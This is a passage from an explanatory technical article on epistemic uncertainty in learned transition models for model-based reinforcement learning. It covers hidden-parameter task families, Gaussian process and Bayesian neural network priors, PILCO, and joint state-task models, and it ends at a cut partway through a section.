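# Epistemic uncertainty in learned transition models, and why it should rise where a task has not explored

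## Transition models, task families and kinds of uncertainty

A transition model is a learned function that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. Such models are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. A state describes the system at one moment, an action is what the agent does to it, and a reward is a number that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent tries to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A transition model lets the agent judge a policy before trying it on the real system. The agent does this by feeding each predicted state back into the model to produce a rollout, which is a sequence of predicted states.

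Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, trained models of a simulated Franka Panda arm with a cube of unknown mass in its gripper. The state consists of fourteen numbers, the positions and velocities of seven joints. The action consists of seven torques, and each step lasts 0.02 seconds. Lee and colleagues tested prediction, not control, but a control task could give a reward of one point for every step on which the cube stays close to a desired path. The state doesn't include the cube's mass, so two arms can hold the same pose, move at the same speed and receive the same torques, yet accelerate differently because one carries 0.1 kilograms and the other carries 2 kilograms.

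Each load defines a task, and the tasks form a family of environments that share most of their dynamics. Hidden parameters are the unobserved quantities, fixed within a task, that make its dynamics differ from those of other tasks. For the arm, they are the cube's mass and centre of mass. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017) writes the dynamics of task $b$ as $T(s' \mid s, a, w_b)$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $w_b$ a short list of hidden parameters. This framework, called HiP-MDP, comes from *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013). Killian and colleagues also applied it to simulated HIV patients with differing physiologies, where each patient is a task.

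The agent has to infer the load from how the arm responds. The model of Lee and colleagues compresses the last twelve time steps, about a quarter of a second, into four numbers. These numbers largely overlap for light and heavy cubes before the arm lifts the cube, but separate by mass once it is in the air. A wrong inference can badly distort the prediction. For a 3-kilogram cube, Lee and colleagues replaced only these numbers, using the averages from 0.1-kilogram cubes. The predicted cube drifted upwards, as if it weighed almost nothing, and the error reached 25.8 centimetres.

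### Why a policy finds the model's mistakes

Engineers fit a transition model by minimising prediction error over recorded transitions, but the agent then uses it to maximise reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this mismatch among the main limitations of learning with a model. Suppose the arm model is slightly wrong in thousands of places, and about half of these errors raise the predicted return of policies that pass through them. A search over policies keeps whichever policy has the highest predicted return, so it selects for these errors as well as for good performance. The longer the search runs, the more of these errors it finds.

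This is model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, defines it by its result: artificially high returns that do not transfer to the true environment. If nobody has recorded the arm holding a heavy cube at full stretch, the model may predict that the arm can swing it around in a tenth of a second. A policy tuned inside the model will rely on that prediction, and the real arm will sag. Good average accuracy gives little protection against this. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one-step predictions can look accurate on average while many-step rollouts distort the estimated returns enough for a policy to exploit.

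How general is the problem? Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another while the true dynamics rank them the other way round. They prove that on any reasonably rich set of policies, such as all those that map states to action probabilities, a model that does not order the policies exactly as reality does must contain such a reversal (setting aside degenerate cases in which all policies score the same). The theorem promises only that a reversal exists, and it may be tiny. So Bhamidipaty and colleagues also work out how far ahead an agent can plan before the model and reality can contradict each other by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

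$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

where $\delta$ measures the model's worst one-step mismatch with reality, from 0 (identical forecasts) to 1 (no overlap). Set $\varepsilon$ to 1, the largest reward a single step can give. A mismatch of 0.01 then allows a horizon of 11 steps, and a mismatch of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate buys about nine times the foresight. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, so it does not apply directly to the arm, whose joint angles vary continuously.

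How much a planner exploits errors in its learned model varies in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that improves its actions by following gradients through a learned model. The paper found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated balancing task, and attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

An agent with a short horizon of two steps will miss a reward that arrives at step fifty. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to short horizons. It bounds the overestimate of a policy's return by a quantity that grows with the length of the rollout and with the worst mismatch inside the region where the agent uses the model. An agent can therefore keep its long rollouts if it stays where the model is accurate. Because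 the model's error can't be measured at states the agent has never reached, the method uses the model's own uncertainty as a stand-in and ends a rollout when that uncertainty passes a threshold.

### Noise and ignorance

Only epistemic uncertainty hints that a transition model may be wrong. It comes from lack of knowledge, so more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and more data cannot reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Before a coin toss, heads and tails are equally likely, and studying the coin will not change that. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. If a robot arm shakes unpredictably in some region, the model may still describe that region well, including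 the shaking, so aleatoric uncertainty there does not suggest that the model is wrong.

The law of total variance splits a forecast into these two parts. Let $m$ range over the candidate models that the data leave open, each weighted by its probability. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(s') = \operatorname{Var}_m\big(\mathbb{E}[s' \mid m]\big) + \mathbb{E}_m\big[\operatorname{Var}(s' \mid m)\big]$$

The left side is the predictive variance. The first term on the right, the variance of the candidates' mean predictions, is epistemic. The second, the average of the noise variances that the candidates predict, is aleatoric. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applied this split to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of single values.

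Suppose two models are equally likely. One predicts a mean of 0 for the next state and the other a mean of 2, and each has a noise variance of 0.25. The overall mean is 1, so the variance of the means is $\tfrac12(0-1)^2+\tfrac12(2-1)^2=1$. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 1.25, of which 1 is epistemic. If further data ruled out one of the models, the total would fall to 0.25 and stay there.

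*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that variance summarises the forecast by its second moments alone. If the noise in the example is Gaussian, the forecast has two peaks, and its density at the overall mean of 1 is only a little over a quarter of its density at 0 or 2. A planner that uses only the mean of 1 and the variance of 1.25 prepares for an outcome that is unlikely under either model.

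Which part of the variance counts as noise depends on what the model can represent. Suppose the two candidate tasks involve a light cube and a heavy one, so that the same pose and torques are followed sometimes by values near 0 and sometimes by values near 2. A model with no variable for the load can only treat the whole variance of 1.25 as noise. If the model has a hidden parameter for the load, 1 of the 1.25 becomes uncertainty about which task this is, which briefly lifting the cube can resolve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two overlapping classes of data that become separable once a second feature is measured.

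Even so, researchers do not agree on how to use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". A model too rigid to fit the dynamics has an error that no amount of data can remove, and the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) finds that some schools of thought call that error aleatoric and others do not. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the two-way split and starting from the decision that the forecast will be used to make.

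An objection that matters more for families of tasks is that "more data" doesn't specify where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, imagines a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two places to take a measurement. Results at the first place are coin flips unrelated to the bit, while the result at the second equals the bit. The uncertainty about the second place is epistemic, but even a million measurements at the first would not reduce it, whereas a single measurement at the second would remove it completely.

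The arm comes close to this case. In the training motions of Lee and colleagues, shifting the cube's centre of mass changed the torques only about 5% as much as changing its mass did, and the four inferred numbers are not visibly ordered by centre of mass. If a faster manoeuvre made the centre of mass decisive, more recordings of the old motions would help little.

### A region that only other tasks have visited

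Suppose twenty arms, each with a different cube, have recorded motions all over the workspace, while a new arm with a new cube has so far moved only close to its base. The shared model's uncertainty about the new arm at full stretch could be low because there is plenty of data near that state, or high because none of that data comes from the new arm's task.

A load of mass $m$ at horizontal distance $r$ from the shoulder adds a gravitational torque of $mgr$ there, with $g$ about 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose motions near the base have determined the mass to within a standard deviation of 0.5 kilograms. The resulting standard deviation in torque is about 0.5 newton metres at a reach of 0.1 metres and about 3.4 at 0.7 metres, where the variance is 49 times as large. If the agent knew the mass exactly, this contribution would vanish at both distances, however little the new arm had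 moved. So the variance should depend on how well the agent has identified its task and how strongly the hidden parameters act in that region, and the agent can't determine either by counting nearby data from other tasks.

In the best-known illustration of this puzzle, Killian and colleagues trained a model on two tasks, "red" and "blue", in a small two-dimensional world. The same move has opposite effects in the two tasks, and the wind blows differently. They then had the model predict the result of moving east, using the hidden parameters inferred for red. The variance of the prediction was three times as large in a region explored only in blue as in one explored often in red. Variance should rise like this when tasks differ so sharply. But they report only variance for this example, not error, so it is unclear whether a threefold rise was too much, too little or about right.

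*Multi-task Gaussian Process Learning of Robot Inverse Dynamics* (Chai, Williams and colleagues, 2008) shows how much prediction error can grow away from the training data. The experiment simulated an arm carrying fifteen loads, and the training data for each load came from only two trajectories, one common to all loads and one of its own. The models predicted the torques that a motion requires, which is the reverse of what a transition model does, but the difficulty is the same. For one joint, models that learned each load separately from 4,000 samples had an average normalised squared error of $3\times10^{-9}$ on new points from the training trajectories, and $3\times10^{-3}$, a million times higher, on trajectories the load had not followed.

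Chai and colleagues then let fourteen of the loads share data through a learned measure of their similarity. This gave lower errors in almost all cases than treating the loads as unrelated or pooling them as if they were identical, and the advantage was largest on the unvisited trajectories. At the waist joint, where the load hardly changed the torque, simple pooling did nearly as well. Data from other tasks therefore help a good deal, and how much they help depends on whether the tasks differ in the torque being predicted.

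### What to ask of an uncertainty estimate

Calling an uncertainty estimate good can mean that it rises away from the data, that it is larger where the errors are larger, or that it has the right size. An estimate can meet one of these criteria and fail the others.

The easiest property to check is whether uncertainty rises away from the data, since a plot is enough, but distance from the data is an imperfect guide to error. Depeweg and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 random moves in "wet-chicken", a simulated river with a waterfall at one edge. Data were scarcest in one corner, but epistemic uncertainty peaked in another, beside the waterfall, where going over the edge sends the agent back to the start and the dynamics are harder to learn. An estimate based only on distance from the data would have peaked in the wrong corner.

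Two correlation measures are commonly used to check whether uncertainty rises with error, and both run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of uncertainty and error follow a straight line. Spearman correlation first replaces the values with their ranks, so it measures only whether greater uncertainty goes with greater error. For errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with uncertainties of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.82. Neither depends on the overall size of the uncertainties, so multiplying them all by ten leaves both correlations unchanged.

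Calibration concerns the size of the uncertainty, and means that stated uncertainty agrees with how often and how far predictions miss. For example, 90% intervals should contain the true next state 90% of the time. Calibration applies to the whole predictive variance, including noise, because both noise and the model's own error contribute to an observed miss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate coverage on average from coverage for each input, and the gap between them can be wide in a family of tasks. If nine predictions in ten concern light cubes, with 95% coverage, and one in ten concerns a heavy cube, with 45%, the average is exactly 90%, even though the intervals for the heavy cube miss more than half the time.

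Which requirement matters most depends on how the uncertainty estimates are used. Cutting off rollouts above an uncertainty threshold mainly requires the estimates to be ranked correctly, though someone still has to choose the threshold. Guaranteeing that a robot arm will hit a person less than once in a million movements requires the estimates to be the right size in the regions with the least data.

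Several competing approaches estimate epistemic uncertainty. Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, compute variance from how closely a new input is related to the recorded ones. Joint models pass state, action and hidden parameters together through one Bayesian neural network, so that a hidden parameter such as load can interact with a part of the state such as posture. Another approach learns a few functions common to all tasks and gives each task its own linear weights. Ensembles train several networks separately and use how much their predictions differ as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Advocates of these approaches disagree about whether the hidden parameters must interact with the state, and about whether noise, uncertainty about the task and uncertainty about the shared dynamics can be separated. They also disagree about how well any of the estimates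 track real error, especially in latent world models, which predict in a learned state representation, and about whether a better estimate makes the resulting policy safer.

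## Why a Bayesian model is less certain away from its data

A Bayesian model starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over candidate functions, and shifts probability towards the candidates that fit the data, producing the posterior. The candidates that remain probable must make similar predictions near the data, but their predictions may differ elsewhere. The spread of these predictions is the model's epistemic uncertainty. The data alone do not determine how large the spread is away from the data, so whether uncertainty rises there depends on the choice of prior.

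In a Gaussian process (GP), this spread has an exact formula. *Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a GP by the property that the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. In a transition model, an input is a state together with an action, and the function $f$ might be the change in one joint's velocity.

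### Computing the variance

Suppose $f$ has a mean of 0 under the prior, and the agent makes one noisy observation $y$ at the input $x_1$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. To predict $f$ at a new input $x_*$, try a multiple of the observation, $cy$. The expected squared error of this guess is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_*)-cy)^2\big]=k(x_*,x_*)-2c\,k(x_*,x_1)+c^2\big(k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2\big)$$

The error is smallest when $c=k(x_*,x_1)/(k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2)$. Putting this value back into the equation gives

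$$\operatorname{Var}\big(f(x_*)\mid y\big)=k(x_*,x_*)-\frac{k(x_*,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}$$

With this choice of $c$, the remaining error is uncorrelated with $y$. Because the quantities are jointly Gaussian, the error is also independent of $y$, so the formula gives the exact posterior variance, not just the error of a good guess.

The first term is the prior variance, which is the model's uncertainty at $x_*$ before it has any data. The second is the reduction due to the observation. Its numerator is large when the values at the two inputs are closely related, and its denominator grows with the noise, because a noisy observation is less informative.

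The most common kernel is the squared exponential. With a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, it is $k(x,x')=\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$. The length scale is roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially. If the noise variance is 0.01, the posterior variance at distance $d$ from the single observation is $1-e^{-d^2}/1.01$. This is about 0.01 at the observation, 0.64 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. These figures include only epistemic uncertainty, so the predictive variance for a new noisy measurement is 0.01 higher everywhere.

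With $n$ observations, the formula becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(f(x_*)\mid \mathbf{y}\big)=k(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf{k}_*^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

where $\mathbf{k}_*$ lists the covariances between $x_*$ and the recorded inputs, $K$ holds the covariances among the recorded inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix discounts repetition. Suppose the first observation is at 0 and the model has to predict at 1. A second observation at 0 lowers the variance there only from 0.636 to 0.634, while a second observation at 2 lowers it to 0.36.

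Far from all the data, the subtracted term goes to zero and the variance returns to its prior value, which is also its maximum. If the real dynamics vary more than the prior variance allows, even the widest error bars will be too narrow.

The formula also contains no observed values, so for a fixed kernel the variance depends on where the agent collected its data, whatever it observed there. Observations of 0.1 and 5 both leave a variance of 0.64 at distance 1, even though 5 is about five standard deviations from the prior mean and is a strong reason to doubt the kernel. In practice, engineers usually fit the length scale, prior variance and noise variance to the data, so the observed values affect the variance indirectly.

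A wrong kernel therefore produces confident errors. Suppose the true function comes from a GP with a length scale of 1, but the model uses a length scale of 3. At distance 2 from the single observation, the model's standard deviation is 0.60, but its typical error is 1.19, about twice as large. With a length scale of 10, the error is almost six times the model's standard deviation. This could happen with a robot joint that swings freely until it hits a mechanical stop. Data from the free part of the swing favour a long length scale, so the model will be confident about positions just beyond the stop.

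Fitting the kernel helps when the data are informative. Rasmussen and Williams drew points from a GP with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted them with the length scale held at other values. With a length scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89 because the model could explain the function's variation only as noise. With a length scale of 0.3, it fell to 0.00005, and the error bars widened rapidly between the points. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, was clearly higher for the correct settings. But it can test the kernel only against observed data, and the joint in the example had never reached its stop.

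### Features that run out

The rise in variance comes from the squared-exponential kernel, and other Bayesian models can do the opposite. Take a model with a single bump-shaped feature, $f(x)=w\exp(-x^2/2)$, where the weight $w$ has a prior variance of 1. The prior variance of $f$ is then $e^{-x^2}$, which is 1 at the centre and only 0.018 at distance 2. Before seeing any data, the model is already nearly certain that the function is zero out there, because it has no way to express anything else. One observation at the centre, again with a noise variance of 0.01, makes the contrast with the GP plain:

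| Distance from the observation | Variance, squared-exponential GP | Variance, one bump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.00018 |

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, analysed this problem in the relevance vector machine, a model already in use. It places a bump-shaped function on each training point and discards most of these bumps during fitting. Its uncertainty is largest near the remaining bumps and falls to the noise level far away. Using features that grow without limit did not solve the problem in their example. A model with $M$ features has only $M$ degrees of freedom, and once enough data have fixed them, the function is determined everywhere.

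Their repair adds one more bump, centred on whichever input the model is about to predict, so that the function can always vary there. They tested it on the simulated dynamics of an eight-link robot arm. The original method kept about 252 of the 2,000 training cases as centres. The repaired model gave the true outcomes about 12% more probability density than the original did, and a full GP gave them about 70% more than the original. Some of the repair's gain came from more accurate means. On Boston house prices, the repair improved the density without a statistically significant change in accuracy, so better variances must account for most of the gain on that data.

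The repair needs the whole training set at prediction time, which defeats the purpose of discarding bumps. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela also show that a model with infinitely many bumps, spread evenly over the whole input space, is exactly a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. That GP stays uncertain far from the data because it has bumps there too.

### PILCO

The best-known use of GP variance in planning is PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011), a method for learning control tasks from very little data. It first takes random actions, then fits a GP for each dimension of the state to predict how that dimension changes given the current state and action. To evaluate a policy, it starts with a Gaussian distribution over states and passes it through the GPs. The result isn't Gaussian, so PILCO replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance (moment matching) and repeats the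 process up to the planning horizon. The predicted distribution widens whenever the rollout enters a region with little data. PILCO then adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost, tries it on the real system, refits the GPs with the new data added, and repeats.

The cost runs from 0 at the target to almost 1 far away, and this shape determines how the policy responds to uncertainty. Let the cost be $1-\exp(-d^2/2)$ at distance $d$ from the target. If the prediction is centred 3 units from the target, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an expected cost of 0.99, and a standard deviation of 2 gives 0.82, because the wider prediction has some chance of landing close. If the prediction is centred on the target, the same standard deviations give 0.005 and 0.55. So PILCO explores uncertain regions while it is failing and avoids them once it is succeeding. This rule does not make exploration safe.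 When Deisenroth and colleagues wanted a robot arm to avoid obstacles, they added collisions to the cost, and the arm then avoided them even during training.

PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. In simulation, it learned harder tasks from 60 to 90 seconds of experience for a double pendulum on a cart, and 20 to 30 seconds for a unicycle with a twelve-dimensional state. On the cart-pole task, it needed at most a tenth as much interaction as any earlier method that learned without expert knowledge.

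In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) tested the effect of the variance by running the simulated cart-pole task with the same GP but discarding its model uncertainty during planning. Success fell from 94.52% to 0%. Random actions almost never bring the pole upright, so the first model must extrapolate to the states that matter most. A single best-guess function gives essentially arbitrary rollouts in those states, and none come near the target, so the policy search has no direction in which to improve.

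A second comparison kept the model uncertainty but replaced moment matching with an approximation that ran five to ten times faster and tends to make forecasts too narrow. Success on the cart-pole fell from about 95% to about 83%. These experiments are good evidence that a planner needs to account for model uncertainty, but they measure task success rather than calibration.

PILCO also has the known flaw of treating model uncertainty as independent noise at every step, even though a model that underestimates friction does so at every step. Over the 25 steps of the simulated cart-pole task, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give a total error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the same error repeated at every step, that figure would be 2.5. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the forecast too narrow, but note that moment matching typically makes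 it too wide.

Neural networks replaced GPs mainly because GPs require so much computation. Exact GP fitting takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. PILCO switched to an approximation after 300 points, which is half a minute of experience at ten actions per second. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training points from a real robot arm, which would have needed a covariance matrix with about two billion entries, so they used an approximation with 4,096 basis functions. Such approximations can bring back the problem of features running out.

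A neural network trains on small batches of data, so the computation for one pass grows only linearly with the amount of data. It can also learn its own features, which matters for images because a standard kernel compares pixels and may treat two slightly shifted views of the same arm as unrelated.

### What a prior on weights implies

The usual prior in a Bayesian neural network (BNN) gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution. This is convenient but hard to justify from knowledge of the task, since nobody knows what value a weight in the third layer of a robot model should have. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for approximate Bayesian inference, calls choosing a good prior on weights "virtually impossible" for this reason. Predictions depend on the prior over functions that the weight prior implies, and that prior over functions may not leave much uncertainty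 away from the data.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show why Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee uncertainty away from the data. Suppose there are only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Data from one small region are enough to identify the correct function, so correct inference removes the uncertainty everywhere, including far from any data. For uncertainty to remain, the prior must include functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

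Real networks have far more than two candidates, but their priors can still be restrictive. With a suitable Gaussian prior on its weights, a network becomes a GP as its layers become infinitely wide. The GP's kernel depends on the activation function, the nonlinear operation that each unit applies. Inference is then exact, so any fault lies in the prior and not in an approximation. The most common activation, ReLU, passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For one hidden layer, a one-dimensional input and unit variances, the prior variance at $x$ is $1+(1+x^2)/2$. Before the model has seen any data, the variance therefore rises from 1.5 at the origin, which is set only by the engineer's choice of coordinates, to 14 at $x=5$.

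The ReLU model is therefore less uncertain than a squared-exponential GP in a data gap near the origin. With observations at −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.01, the ReLU kernel leaves a variance of 0.35 at the midpoint, about a quarter of its prior value there. The squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 leaves 96% of its prior variance. The ReLU model's lower uncertainty could be justified if the function is almost straight between the two points, but no observations between them confirm that.

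D'Angelo and Henning found similar behaviour on two clusters of points in the plane. The uncertainty of the squared-exponential GP followed the clusters closely, but that of the infinitely wide ReLU network did not. Networks of moderate width gave similar results to their infinite counterparts when sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but comparatively accurate method. Replacing ReLU with a cosine activation made the uncertainty resemble that of the squared-exponential GP. When the model was trained on images of handwritten digits, its most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than its least uncertain picture of clothing, a kind of object it had never seen. This compares only the two extremes, so it shows that a familiar kind of image can get higher uncertainty than an unfamiliar one, but not how often that happens.

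Depth can make the prior even more restrictive. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) sampled functions from networks with standard Gaussian priors and tanh activations. As the networks grew from two layers to eight, the sampled functions became closer to horizontal lines. If every candidate function were exactly flat, one accurate observation would determine the function's value everywhere.

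Exact inference over the weights is infeasible for networks of ordinary size, so engineers often use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) notes that Bayesian neural networks fitted this way often underestimate uncertainty between separated clusters of data. This is a serious weakness for a transition model, because its data often come from a few separate behaviours, such as reaching and lifting, with little in between.

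### Putting the prior on the outputs

If weights are the wrong place to express ignorance, one remedy is to express it directly in the predictions. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, do this during training. They add random noise to each recorded input $x$ to get a nearby input $\tilde{x}$, and train the network to give a wide distribution there. In its simplest form, the loss is

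$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde{y}\mid\tilde{x})\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}(\tilde{y}\mid\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards fitting the data. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's forecast at the noisy input is from a chosen wide distribution, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. In the BNN version, the second term acts on the spread of the predicted mean, so it raises epistemic uncertainty, not the noise estimate.

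The noisy inputs lie only just outside the training data. Hafner and colleagues assume that high uncertainty at this boundary will spread to everything beyond it. In their main illustration, a sine curve with data in two bands, an ordinary BNN was overconfident outside the bands, and the new prior prevented this. It also led to better choices of where to collect more data. The method scaled to 700,000 flight-delay records and improved on published results. However, whether uncertainty spreads across a large gap is much easier to check in one dimension than in the robot arm's fourteen.

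The engineer still has to choose how much noise to add and how wide the target distribution should be. For a family of tasks, if the inputs are only states and actions, the method would not raise uncertainty for a new arm in regions that other arms have visited, because those regions count as familiar.

Function-space priors go further and specify the whole family of plausible functions, usually with a GP. Tran and colleagues adjust the prior on the weights until functions sampled from the network resemble functions sampled from a chosen GP, and only then use the data. This gave better predictions than standard priors on a wide range of problems. They concede that using a GP as the target is a heuristic and that no theory shows it is the best choice. Other researchers learn the prior from earlier tasks, or add fixed random functions to the members of an ensemble.

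Since 2025, several papers have made such priors more practical. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) made the activation functions trainable as well, and found that a network with a single wide hidden layer could then match complicated target priors. The *laplax* library includes a method that puts a GP prior on the function while training the network, then approximates the posterior with a Gaussian around the trained weights. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to learned dynamics, with networks that predict how fast a ship's state changes.

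The 2026 paper on ship trajectories also describes a mathematical obstacle to keeping a network close to a GP prior. The natural method is to penalise the KL divergence between them, but this divergence is infinite for any standard GP with unlimited degrees of freedom. A network with finitely many weights can produce only a small subset of the functions that the GP allows, and the GP gives that subset zero probability. The relevance vector machine, a much smaller model, has the same limitation.

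In practice, methods avoid the obstacle by comparing the network and the GP at a finite set of inputs. D'Angelo and Henning object that someone must choose these inputs in advance, and that nothing guarantees the desired uncertainty outside the region they cover. This may be acceptable for a robot arm with known joint limits, since an engineer can spread the inputs over the positions and speeds it can reach. Choosing inputs is much harder for camera images, because nobody can list in advance what the robot might see.

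Two papers from October 2026 propose putting a prior on the data instead of on weights or functions. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* treats the distribution that produced the data as unknown, and traces the trained network's uncertainty back to it. The prior is a Dirichlet process, whose base distribution describes what data might look like before any arrive. With $n$ real points and a prior strength of $\alpha$, the base distribution keeps an average share of $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ in the posterior. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* supports the same approach by arguing that weight priors can't distinguish regions full of data from empty ones. But the engineer must still choose a prior, now in the form of a base distribution that puts plausible data in the empty regions.

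Ordinary BNNs can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained image classifiers on 5,000 examples or fewer and compared five Bayesian scores for detecting unfamiliar images with four non-Bayesian ones. The Bayesian scores did better than their non-Bayesian counterparts. This result is compatible with D'Angelo and Henning's analysis, because a BNN can outperform a single network and still be overconfident in many places. The result also concerns models that pick a label rather than models that predict a next state.

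More uncertainty away from the data is not always better. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a periodic function with two GPs, one using a squared-exponential kernel and the other a periodic kernel. The periodic GP stayed confident far beyond the data, and its average squared error on held-out points was 0.014, against 0.029 for the other, though both figures varied a good deal between runs. Its confidence was justified because the function was periodic. Likewise, a model of the arm with the law of gravitational torque built into its prior can be confident at full stretch once the cube's mass is known, whereas a squared-exponential GP would need data from full stretch. But if the cube were instead a half-full bottle whose contents shifted as the arm extended, the GP's wide error bars would be the more accurate forecast.

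## The case for modelling state and task jointly

The joint approach adds the hidden parameters $w$ to the inputs of the transition model, so all the arms share one function $f(s,a,w)$. A recording from another arm then counts as data at the same state but a different $w$. How much it helps with the new arm depends on how much the loads differ, just as the usefulness of a recording from another pose depends on how much the poses differ.

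The original HiP-MDP instead combined functions of the state linearly, with separate weights for each task. Killian and colleagues object that this version needed every task to go through the same states and actions during training. Engineers can meet this requirement by driving robots to the same positions, but doctors can't meet it because they can't make patients' illnesses follow the same course.

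### What another task's data are worth

A Gaussian process shows the effect of joint inputs exactly. Write $x$ for the state and action together, and let the kernel be a product of one kernel over $x$ and one over tasks:

$$k\big((x,w),(x',w')\big)=k_X(x,x')\,k_W(w,w')$$

This choice is common, though few people make it deliberately. As Sæmundsson, Hofmann and Deisenroth (2018) point out in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variable Gaussian Processes*, a squared-exponential kernel on the combined inputs is already a product of this kind. The squared distances add in the exponent, so their exponentials multiply.

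Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the model has one observation at the state and action being predicted, but from another task. If the task kernel gives the two tasks a correlation of $\rho$, the one-observation formula gives a posterior variance of $1-\rho^2/1.01$.

| Correlation between the tasks | Variance left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
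| 0 | 1 |

When the correlation between two tasks is 0, the model is as uncertain about one task in a state that only the other has visited as if neither had been there. More visits by the other task hardly change this. At a correlation of 0.9, even unlimited observations of the other task leave a variance of 0.19, because they only determine what that task does.

Data from a second task can help much more. Suppose two recorded loads, one lighter and one heavier than the new load, are equally far from it in $w$, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with it. With a squared-exponential kernel, one observation from each leaves a variance of 0.03. Data from twenty arms with well-spread loads could therefore justify low uncertainty about a new arm at full stretch, provided the model is given the new load.

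The product kernel gives two tasks the same correlation at every state, but a load has more effect the farther the arm reaches. The kernel will therefore leave too much variance when the arm is folded, too little when it is fully extended, or both. A neural network can learn that the load matters more in some poses than in others.

### The 2017 network

Killian and colleagues first built the joint model as a GP, in a two-page paper. They then replaced the GP with a Bayesian neural network:

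$$s'\approx\hat T^{(\mathrm{BNN})}(s,a,w_b)+\epsilon,\qquad w_b\sim\mathcal N(\mu_w,\Sigma_b),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_n^2)$$

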